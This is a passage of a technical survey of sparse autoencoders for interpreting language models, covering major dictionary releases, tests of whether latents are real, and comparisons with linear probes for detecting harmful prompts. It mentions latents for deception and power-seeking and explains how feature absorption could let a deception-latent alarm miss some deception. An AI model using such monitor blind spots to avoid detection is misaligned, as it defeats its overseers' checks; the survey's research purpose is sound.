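The best-known latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all the passages that activate it most strongly mention the bridge, and it responds more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. The latent responds to more than particular words. When Templeton and colleagues gave the model the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, this latent had the highest average activation of all 34 million in every language. It was also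 active on photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text.

Other latents were more abstract. One in the smallest dictionary became active when the variable "right" was misspelled as "rihgt" in a Python program. It also responded to the same typo in C and in Scheme, a very different programming language, but not in an English sentence. Division by zero and functions that received the wrong kind of input activated it too, so the team labelled it as a latent for errors in code and suspected that it was one of many. Another latent was active on the names of functions that add numbers, including those that do so indirectly. If a function "bar" only calls another function "foo", the latent was active on "bar" when "foo" adds and inactive when "foo" multiplies.

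Templeton and colleagues picked these examples because they were interesting, so they don't show what a typical latent is like. To study typical latents, the team drew 100 latents and 100 MLP neurons at random. Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, explained each one and predicted its activity on new text. On average, its predictions were significantly better for the latents. Most latents also didn't duplicate a neuron. In a random sample, 82 per cent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer.

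These tests mostly measure whether the concept is present when the latent is active. Testing whether the latent is active whenever the concept is present proved much harder, because it requires an unbiased collection of text about the concept, and a latent may represent something narrower than its label. A researcher needs both results to use the bridge latent as a detector.

The dictionaries also contained safety-related latents, including ones for security flaws and backdoors in code, racial slurs and subtler bias, deception, power-seeking, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and biological weapons. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into their existence, because representing the concept of lying is different from lying. A model would have difficulty following a crime novel, for example, without some representation of deceit.

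### Steering with the Golden Gate Bridge

The team tested whether the labels also described the latents' effects by "clamping" latents, or holding them at a chosen strength while the model ran. When they clamped the bridge latent to ten times its highest recorded strength, Claude started to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Clamping the code-error latent to three times its maximum made the model produce an error message for a correct program. Clamping it to a large negative value made the model ignore a real bug and give the corrected program's output. When they clamped the addition latent high, the model reported that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returned 3.

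This is good evidence that the labels are accurate, because the researchers wrote them from text on which the latents were active, then tested them on prompts where the latents were inactive, and the effects still matched. It is much weaker evidence that the latents are the model's own units. Steering shows that later layers respond to a direction, but they might respond in much the same way to a direction that blends several of the model's real units or captures only part of one. A strength of ten times the maximum is also far outside normal operation. In one result closer to ordinary use, the model worked through a program containing an addition function, and the addition latent was among the ten with the largest estimated effect on the answer.

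### OpenAI's scaling laws

The following month, OpenAI published results from its own large run on GPT-4. Gao and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens. They read the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network, hoping for a layer with many features that wasn't yet specialised in predicting the next token. The autoencoder was so large that they had to split it into 512 parts. They used passages of only 64 tokens, which they acknowledged might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

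OpenAI's researchers found latents for the same concept in several languages, and for technical ideas such as rings in algebra. To test whether the autoencoders had learned concepts that people would expect, they used 61 yes-or-no classification tasks and looked for the single latent that best predicted the answers to each. Scores on GPT-4 improved as training went on, although the autoencoder never saw the labels. But a large fraction of the randomly chosen examples of latents' activity, especially in GPT-4, still didn't have a single clear meaning. The researchers hoped that better techniques and larger scale would fix this.

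Their main contribution was to measure how reconstruction improves with size. For autoencoders trained until they stopped improving, they fitted the share of variance left unexplained, L, to a formula with two inputs, the total number of latents n and the number active per token k:

L = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

With k fixed at 32, this simplifies to about

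L = 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

The first term shrinks slowly as the dictionary grows. According to the formula, 1 million latents leave about 36 per cent of the variance unexplained and 16 million leave about 30 per cent. Halving the first term takes roughly 70 times as many latents. The second term doesn't depend on n, so with 32 active latents even an unlimited dictionary would leave about 20 per cent unexplained. Raising k to 128 lowers that floor only to about 18 per cent, though it makes the first term shrink faster. OpenAI fitted the formula to the runs it had enough compute for, and training of the 16-million-latent autoencoder ran out of compute while the autoencoder was still improving.

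The floor surprised Gao and colleagues, since a large enough autoencoder can in principle copy any activation. Their best guess was that activations contain some unstructured noise. When they trained autoencoders on pure random noise, the error fell far more slowly as the autoencoders grew than it did on GPT-2 Small's activations. This makes the guess plausible, but the missing part could still have a structure that a sum of a few directions cannot express.

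Larger dictionaries also need more data. For GPT-4, the number of tokens required grew as n^0.65, so doubling the latents took about 1.6 times as many tokens. Each token also took about twice as much computation to process, so the total computation roughly tripled. Tokens can't keep growing more slowly than latents forever, because each latent would eventually get almost no training examples. The most important trend for frontier models is that, within the GPT-4 family, larger language models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

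### Lost performance as lost compute

Gao and colleagues preferred to express the damage from imperfect reconstructions as lost training computation, because the percentage of unexplained variance doesn't measure how much worse the model gets. When GPT-4 ran on the reconstructions, its loss matched that of a model trained with about 10 per cent of its computation. The figure is so low because tiny improvements in loss take a lot of computation late in training, and many of a model's most impressive abilities may depend on those improvements.

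The compute measure also has weaknesses. It equates the altered GPT-4 with a smaller model, but a smaller model might be slightly worse at everything, while the altered one might lose a few rare skills completely. The loss is an average over ordinary text, and the 10 per cent figure applies to replacing activations at only one layer.

### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

Outsiders couldn't build much on either run because Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 were proprietary. Most also couldn't afford to train a comprehensive set of dictionaries themselves. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) addressed both problems by training JumpReLU autoencoders on Google's open Gemma 2 models and publishing the weights. They trained separate dictionaries for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, and also covered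 three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The main release had more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. Covering every layer was important for circuit analysis, which has to follow a computation from one layer to the next.

Together, the main autoencoders had more than 30 million latents, many of them probably duplicates. Training them took over 20 per cent of the computation that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Eight billion activations from one site in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model fill about 110 terabytes, and the whole project stored roughly 22 petabytes. The team kept the activations on disk because rerunning the language model would have cost at least ten times as much as storing them for up to 100 days.

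Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, extended this work to all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and added versions for the chat models. McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data, five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope, and trained dictionaries with over a trillion parameters in total, far more than the language models contain. Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents, and four layers of each model also have residual-stream dictionaries of up to a million.

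The release also includes dictionaries that span several layers. Their parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, because each layer's latents need separate weights for every later layer they write to. To save training time, McDougall and colleagues started from trained single-layer autoencoders and left out latents that duplicated one from an earlier layer. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders, which are used for circuit tracing, only for the two smallest models.

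### Dictionaries available in 2026

By 2026, the Sonnet and GPT-4 models used in the earlier runs were long out of date. Anthropic had moved on to dictionaries that span layers. It published work on crosscoders, which share one dictionary across several layers or models, in October 2024 and on circuit tracing in March 2025. Google DeepMind had made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority by the time it announced Gemma Scope 2.

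The biggest newcomer was Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the open Qwen models. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which Alibaba Cloud dates to April, covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Each layer has two TopK autoencoders, for a total of 544, and each autoencoder has 32,000 to 128,000 latents. Two of the models use a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of many alternative MLPs. The largest has 35 billion parameters.

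The Qwen Team presents the latents mainly as tools for improving models. In one example, a Qwen3 model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The team ranked the latents by strength, found a highly active one for Chinese text, and suppressed it. The answer then stayed in English. The team used another latent to shift a story from modern to classical Chinese. These examples were selected, as was the Golden Gate demonstration.

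Anyone can look through the latents on Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* page, and some people now train their own autoencoders. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* has one for each of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers, with 40,960 latents apiece. Each was trained on 110 million tokens of programming text, so they are best suited to code. The labs used far more text, billions of tokens.

### Comparing the runs

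The table below puts the main runs side by side. A dash means no figure, not zero.

| | Bricken and colleagues | Templeton and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Lieberum and colleagues | McDougall and colleagues | *Qwen-Scope* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2023 | 2024 | 2024 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Model | One-layer transformer | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | Gemma 3 (270M to 27B) | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 (1.7B to 35B) |
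| Site | MLP neurons | Residual stream, middle layer | Residual stream, five-sixths through | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs; all layers of 2B and 9B, three of 27B | The same three sites, all layers | Residual stream, all layers |
| SAE type | ReLU with L1 | ReLU with L1 | TopK | JumpReLU | JumpReLU with Matryoshka loss | TopK |
| Latents per dictionary | 512 to 131,072 | 1M, 4M and 34M | 16M | 16,000 to 1M | 16,000 to 1M | 32,000 to 128,000 |
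| Tokens per dictionary | 8 billion | – | 40 billion | 4 to 16 billion | – | – |
| L0 | – | Under 300 | – | Several levels | 10 to 150 | 50 or 100 |
| Dead latents | – | 2%, 35% and 65% | 7% | – | – | "Negligible" in almost all |
| Fidelity | – | At least 65% of variance explained | 98.2% of loss recovered; equal to 10% of training compute | Rise in loss, by dictionary | Rise in loss, by dictionary | – |
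| Released | Browser for latents | Paper with browsable latents | Code and browser; weights only for GPT-2 Small | Weights | Weights | Weights |

In the fidelity row, Sonnet's 65 per cent and GPT-4's 98.2 per cent measure different things, and the second measure is easy to score highly on, so the figures don't show that OpenAI's reconstruction was better. Even comparing two figures for variance explained can be misleading if they come from different layers. In GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction got harder with depth through most of the network, and that the same amount of error harmed predictions more in later layers.

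The choice of tokens also affects the reported share of variance explained. The first token of a passage often has an activation more than ten times as long as the others, and autoencoders reconstruct it very easily, so including such tokens at full size can raise that share without improving the dictionary. Gao and colleagues rescaled all activations to the same length, Lieberum and colleagues left out the special token that begins each text, and the Qwen Team discarded extremely long activations.

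L0, the average number of latents active per token, is easier to compare, but only alongside fidelity and the size of the language model. Fifty active latents might describe a small model's activations well and a large model's poorly. Total dictionary size is also a poor basis for comparison. Gemma Scope's 30 million latents are spread over hundreds of dictionaries, and many describe the same concept at neighbouring layers, whereas Sonnet's 34 million all describe a single point in the network.

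The shares of dead latents for Sonnet and GPT-4 come closest to a fair comparison, because OpenAI adopted Anthropic's definition of a dead latent. By that definition, OpenAI's dictionary had about 15 million working latents and Anthropic's about 12 million, although Anthropic's had twice as many latents in total.

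## Controlled tests of whether the latents are real

A dictionary can have 12 million working latents even if none of them matches a unit of the model's computation. Researchers have no true list of features to check the latents against, but they can test the method on untrained networks or on artificial data built from features they chose themselves. They can also train two autoencoders on the same model and compare the latents each one learns.

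### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. A scan measures so many regions that some will match any pattern by chance, and the analysis hadn't corrected for that. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. An explanation of a network is a statistical estimate, so researchers should test it against an explicit null hypothesis, for instance that the network's weights are random. The paper gives an example using BERT, an early language model from Google, with random weights. A simple probe used the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews to predict, better than chance, whether each sentence was positive.

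Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they also ran the trained models on noise, with a new random vector for every token so that no latent could track a word. A language model then explained 100 latents from each autoencoder and used the explanations to predict which tokens activated each latent. Its predictions were little better than chance on the noise control. But on the largest model, the scores for the random copies overlapped with those for the trained model.

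A likely reason is that text is already sparse. Most words are rare, and a random network still gives the same word similar activations each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word and a labelling model can easily describe it. However, Heap and colleagues found that latents in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while those in the random copies stayed tied to one token or a few.

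A high average labelling score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned. The random-network result casts much less doubt on particular latents. The Golden Gate Bridge latent responded to the bridge in several languages and in photographs, and the fact that a random network treats the same word alike can't explain that.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model as it was and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. With a frozen decoder, the latents keep their random starting directions, and training only changes when and how strongly they activate. With a frozen encoder, a random projection of the activation determines each latent's activity, and training sets only its threshold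 and direction. A soft-frozen decoder can change, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders with an L0 of 160. The probing tests measure how accurately the best one or five latents predict a property of a text, such as its language or sentiment. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The editing test, RAVEL, replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language.

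| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 85.2% | 78.5% | 57.0% | 47.5% |
| Probing with one latent | 72.1% | 65.9% | 69.2% | 63.8% |
| Probing with five latents | 84.9% | 72.3% | 79.7% | 73.1% |
| Editing score | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Labelling scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7. With tens of thousands of random directions, some will align with a common concept by chance.

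In significance tests by Korznikov and colleagues, trained SAEs did better than the random baselines in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Their conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs is therefore too strong. The soft-frozen decoder baseline is also only partly random. Its encoder is trained, and a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its start can still gain a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction during training, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The frozen encoder is a better random baseline for labelling and probing, which depend on when latents activate, and it scored well below the trained version on both probing tests.

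They reasonably describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of the method. If a random baseline scores well, the test is easy to pass, but trained latents that pass it could still be meaningful. This accounts for most of the evidence from random networks and frozen parts, but not for cases where trained SAEs miss features that researchers planted, or where two SAEs trained on the same model disagree.

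### How reliable the benchmarks are

The probing and editing tests come from *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues that is now the standard way to compare SAEs. It also measures reconstruction, automatic labelling, feature absorption and unlearning (suppressing latents to remove one area of knowledge while preserving the rest). In two further tests, researchers remove latents and check the effect on a probe. For spurious correlation removal, they train the probe on biased data, such as examples in which all the doctors are male, and measure how much of the bias disappears when they remove the latents for gender. For targeted probe perturbation, they remove the latents most closely tied to one category, such as a profession, and check whether only the probe for that category gets worse.

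Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of these tests. He first ran each test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. For one-latent probing, two single runs have to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The trained and frozen-decoder autoencoders in the table differ by only 0.029. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, so a smaller difference would be enough, but theirs still wasn't statistically significant. Targeted probe perturbation was far noisier. With 50 latents removed, the average score was 0.094, and scores had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable.

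To check whether spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation measure what they should, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on artificial data from *SynthSAEBench*, where the true features are known, and built a perfect autoencoder from those features. The perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of the trained ones on spurious correlation removal at its usual setting. With 500 latents removed, the correlation between this score and how well the learned directions matched the true ones was −0.64, so better autoencoders tended to score worse. For the usual version of targeted probe perturbation, there was almost no correlation (−0.03). On Gemma 2 2B, with 500 latents removed, both scores fell as training went on. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

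Probing with four latents did better, with a correlation with the same measure of between 0.65 and 0.76, depending on the task. The most reliable test in the audit was a newer version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, but even this separated similar designs poorly. Among four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, only 7 of 34 scores showed differences clearly larger than the noise, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. A small improvement over an earlier design on one run of these tests may therefore be luck. Chanin couldn't check labelling or RAVEL against the true features, because both need real language.

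### Recovering planted features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether SAEs recover features from artificial data. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. To make the task easier, they gave every autoencoder 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

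The next version made some features much rarer than others, as in real models. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the other three between 7 and 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most frequent. This is much more damaging to the case for SAEs than the random baselines, because the trained SAEs missed most of the features despite respectable reconstruction scores. TopK's success in the first version shows that the data contained enough information to find the features. On Gemma, though, TopK had no similar advantage over its frozen versions, so switching to it probably won't solve the problem.

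It is uncertain how much this applies to real models. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 active features of strength 1 together shift the reading of an absent feature by about 0.45. In Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 entries, even 100 such features in random directions would shift it by only about 0.2. This greater interference made the artificial task harder than the real one, but its features also occurred independently, which made them easier to separate than real concepts that tend to appear together.

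The result can also depend on whether researchers train the SAE in the same coordinates in which they created the features. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) generated data by combining 16 directions in eight dimensions, then stretched some dimensions up to 100 times as much as others. The average similarity between learned and true directions was 0.84 when they trained an SAE in the original coordinates, but about 0.5 when they trained it in coordinates stretched or compressed relative to those, although the data contained the same information. Nobody knows in which coordinates a real model's features are sparse, if they are sparse at all, so success on artificial data doesn't guarantee success on a language model.

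### Different seeds, different latents

If a model has one true set of features and SAEs find it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on one MLP of Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, and the SAEs differed only in their random starting weights. An algorithm paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the total similarity across pairs, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

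Two SAEs trained with different random seeds shared only 42 per cent of their latents. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents still appeared in none of the other eight. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared only 30 per cent. This overlap is still far above chance, because unrelated directions in hundreds of dimensions almost never reach a similarity of 0.7, the threshold for a match. Some latents are therefore stable across seeds, especially those that activate most often.

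Some of the unshared latents are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the autoencoder trained from the other seed had no similar latent, so a single training run can miss latents that researchers would want. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased agreement between seeds, while larger dictionaries reduced it. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK, and earlier studies of small ones on GPT-2 had reported over 90 per cent agreement. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in the first Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Similar latents at neighbouring layers of that release may partly result from that.

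Training on more data also makes latents more consistent between runs. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared BatchTopK SAEs trained on small samples of Gemma 2 2B's activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of closely matched latents rose from 2 per cent with 5 million tokens to 29 per cent with 50 million. Yet at 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the large run. Researchers who stop training when reconstruction levels off may therefore keep latents that another run wouldn't reproduce.

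*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the general problem non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit a system equally well. Comparing a trained network with a random one can't solve this, because each explanation might fit the trained network better than the random one. Researchers would have to restrict which explanations they allow, or run experiments for which the explanations predict different results.

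The disagreement may matter less than it seems. Gerasimov and colleagues, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and lie in groups of directions that recur across seeds. Two runs might find the same plane but describe it with different pairs of axes, as one map could use north and east and another north-east and south-east. If this is right, the unstable latents aren't just noise. But the choice of axes is still arbitrary, so a list of individual latents can't serve as a list of the model's parts.

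### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting also makes dictionaries differ, because larger ones divide the same concept among more latents. Bricken and colleagues, for instance, saw a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a Gemma Scope dictionary with separate latents for words starting with "L" and with "l". This is mostly harmless, since a researcher who wants both can find and combine them.

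Feature absorption is worse because it is easy to overlook. The same study examined a latent in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B that seemed to represent words starting with "s". It was active on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell that word and a linear probe could detect its first letter. A separate latent for "short" was active instead, and its direction included some of the "starts with s" direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed this latent, the model became much worse at naming the first letter of "short". Removing everything except the "starts with s" part had no significant effect, so the latent for "short" had absorbed part of the general feature.

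This happens because SAEs are trained to be sparse, which also favours a single "red triangle" latent over separate ones for colour and shape. Every occurrence of "short" starts with "s", so one latent can represent both facts, and the SAE can activate fewer latents without losing accuracy. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training an SAE with four latents on artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only together with another, the latent for the more general feature did not activate whenever the specific one was present.

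They found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases in which the general latent doesn't activate at all and one other latent clearly takes its place. A safety team that used a deception latent as an alarm could miss some kinds of deception for the same reason. Even if every example that activated the latent involved deception, those examples wouldn't show which kinds fail to activate it.

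The main reply is Bussmann and colleagues' finding that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption. This answers much of the criticism about absorption and some about latents that merge separate concepts. The design isn't meant to make SAEs trained with different random seeds learn the same latents, and it didn't help SAEs find the rare features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

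In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a large enough SAE would find canonical units, their term for a unique and complete set of atomic units, which don't break down into smaller parts. They trained eight SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 Small.

To test completeness, they moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. They counted a latent as new if adding it improved reconstruction, since duplicating information the smaller dictionary already had usually made reconstruction worse. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and on text that activated this latent, the smaller SAE's error rose about twice as much as the larger one's. Each of the four doublings they examined,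 up to 12,288 latents, added latents with information the smaller dictionary lacked. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but the experiment can't rule out that new latents would eventually stop appearing in much larger ones.

To test whether latents can be broken into smaller parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the 49,152 latents in a large dictionary. The second SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with "E". To check such breakdowns, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the original latent out of five. GPT-4o-mini was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of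 small SAEs trained directly on the model's activations.

The breakdown explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so much of each latent may not reduce to such parts. It also doesn't show that the model builds its representation of Einstein from them. Still, the two experiments suggest that training a bigger dictionary won't be enough to solve the problem. A larger dictionary finds things that a smaller one misses, but it also merges some concepts that were separate in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues studied only two small models and no very large SAEs, and they were unsure whether canonical units exist. Until someone finds such units, they suggest trying several dictionary sizes and keeping whichever works best for the task.

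## Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

A dictionary could be useful even if it isn't a true list of the model's parts. Several teams tested whether SAEs are useful by comparing them with much simpler methods on practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues published a test on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The task was to tell from the layer 20 activations whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose. Only the user's intent mattered, so a harmful request still counted as harmful if it included a successful jailbreak, which is text that gets a model to ignore its safety training.

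The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe uses every number in the activation, so it can learn accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe that uses only a few SAE latents is less able to do this. If those latents represent concepts such as violence or danger, the probe should also keep working when the style of the prompts changes.

The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless instructions from another. The researchers added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests and made other prompts innocuous by adding an instruction, such as to count the words in the text. A further 3,850 examples were out of distribution, which means they differed in kind from the training examples. They came from other collections and had new jailbreaks and new innocuous instructions, such as to repeat the text in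 capitals, and some of them sounded toxic but were harmless.

The score was the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training examples and about 0.999 out of distribution. The best single latent couldn't separate the training examples well. With about 20 latents, SAE probes were nearly perfect on new prompts like the training examples but clearly worse out of distribution, the opposite of what the team had expected.

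One possible reason was that Google DeepMind had trained these SAEs on ordinary text, not on the chat model's replies. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's full reconstruction of each activation. Out of distribution, these probes had an AUROC 0.048 lower than probes on the original activations, or 0.039 lower after the chat training. The original probe ranked at most about one pair of prompts in 1,000 wrongly, while the probe on the reconstruction ranked about one in 20 wrongly. The reconstruction had lost information that the task needed. On familiar prompts the AUROC fell by only about 0.002, so testing on those alone would have missed the problem. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) describes a similar loss for partisanship in tweets, where 64 active latents captured most but not all of the signal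 in the raw activations.

### Why the latents might have failed

Smith and colleagues considered several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE wouldn't isolate it. It may also be vague and depend on the labeller's values, though it would then be surprising that a linear probe generalised so well.

Alternatively, the concept may be simple, but the SAE may have learned its components badly, or the dictionary may lack some of the directions. Better training could fix either problem. The dictionary may also represent accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones, in which case limiting a probe to a few latents gives no protection against the accidental ones. People could then remove the misleading latents by hand, but the team had in effect already done this when it used latents to clean up its data.

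They suspected a mixture of these causes. They also said they were no longer sure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data, which makes the result harder to interpret.

### Across 113 datasets

A single task could be a bad match for SAEs, so in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. Most of their results come from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes.

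They asked whether a practitioner who already had five standard methods, including logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe) and small neural networks, would gain anything from SAE probes. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose the best method, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, then compared the two choices on separate test data. This guards against the common error of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever happened to do best on the test.

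With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder, because a few meaningful latents should help most when data is poor. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. Across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer ones tended to do slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

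On data that differed from the training examples, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One latent identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored 0.64 on French translations because it wasn't active on the French phrase. The Golden Gate Bridge latent was active in more than one language, but a label such as "mentions of living rooms" doesn't show whether a latent is limited to one.

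### Anthropic's classifier and the choice of baseline

In October 2024, a team at Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed probes on raw activations at detecting misuse related to biology. Kantamneni and colleagues pointed out that this result came from a single dataset and that the comparison may have been unfair. The Anthropic team had used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, which lets a classifier use evidence from many tokens, and had done the same with each entry of the raw activation for the baseline.

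Taking the highest value of each entry across tokens works for latents but poorly for raw activations. If features are directions, a single entry of a raw activation means little by itself. The highest values of different entries also come from different tokens, so together they form a vector that may not resemble any activation the model produced.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested how much this mattered on a random sample of their own datasets. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, SAE probes had beaten the baselines on 2.2 per cent of datasets. Taking each latent's highest strength across the prompt raised that to 19.6 per cent. They then gave the baseline a better way to use the whole prompt, a probe that learns how much weight to give each token. The SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7 per cent, so more than half of their apparent wins had depended on a weak baseline.

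### Removing knowledge

There is less evidence on unlearning. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons from a model by holding related latents at fixed values, and found this less effective than existing methods. By contrast, Karvonen and colleagues removed latents to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, and beat their baselines when labelled data was scarce. Smith and colleagues considered successes like this somewhat niche, since whether something is a regular expression is a simple concept that is probably easy for an SAE to learn, but they counted unlearning in image-generating models among the "signs of life".

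### Steering towards 500 concepts

SAEs might be better suited to steering than to classification, because the Golden Gate demonstration showed that a single latent can dramatically change a model's behaviour. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat models, with 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. The concepts came from published labels of Gemma Scope latents, so each had a latent that supposedly represented it. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept for the methods that needed them.

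For detection, each method had to recognise texts that contained the concept, including among near misses that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, the model answered general instructions while each method tried to bring the concept into the answer. A judge model rated the presence of the concept, the relevance to the instruction and the fluency as 0, 1 or 2, and the overall score was their harmonic mean:

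score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so a model gets 0 for a response that is only about the concept and doesn't address the question.

The table gives averages over both models and both layers. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of extra weights. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction for detection and steering together.

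| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
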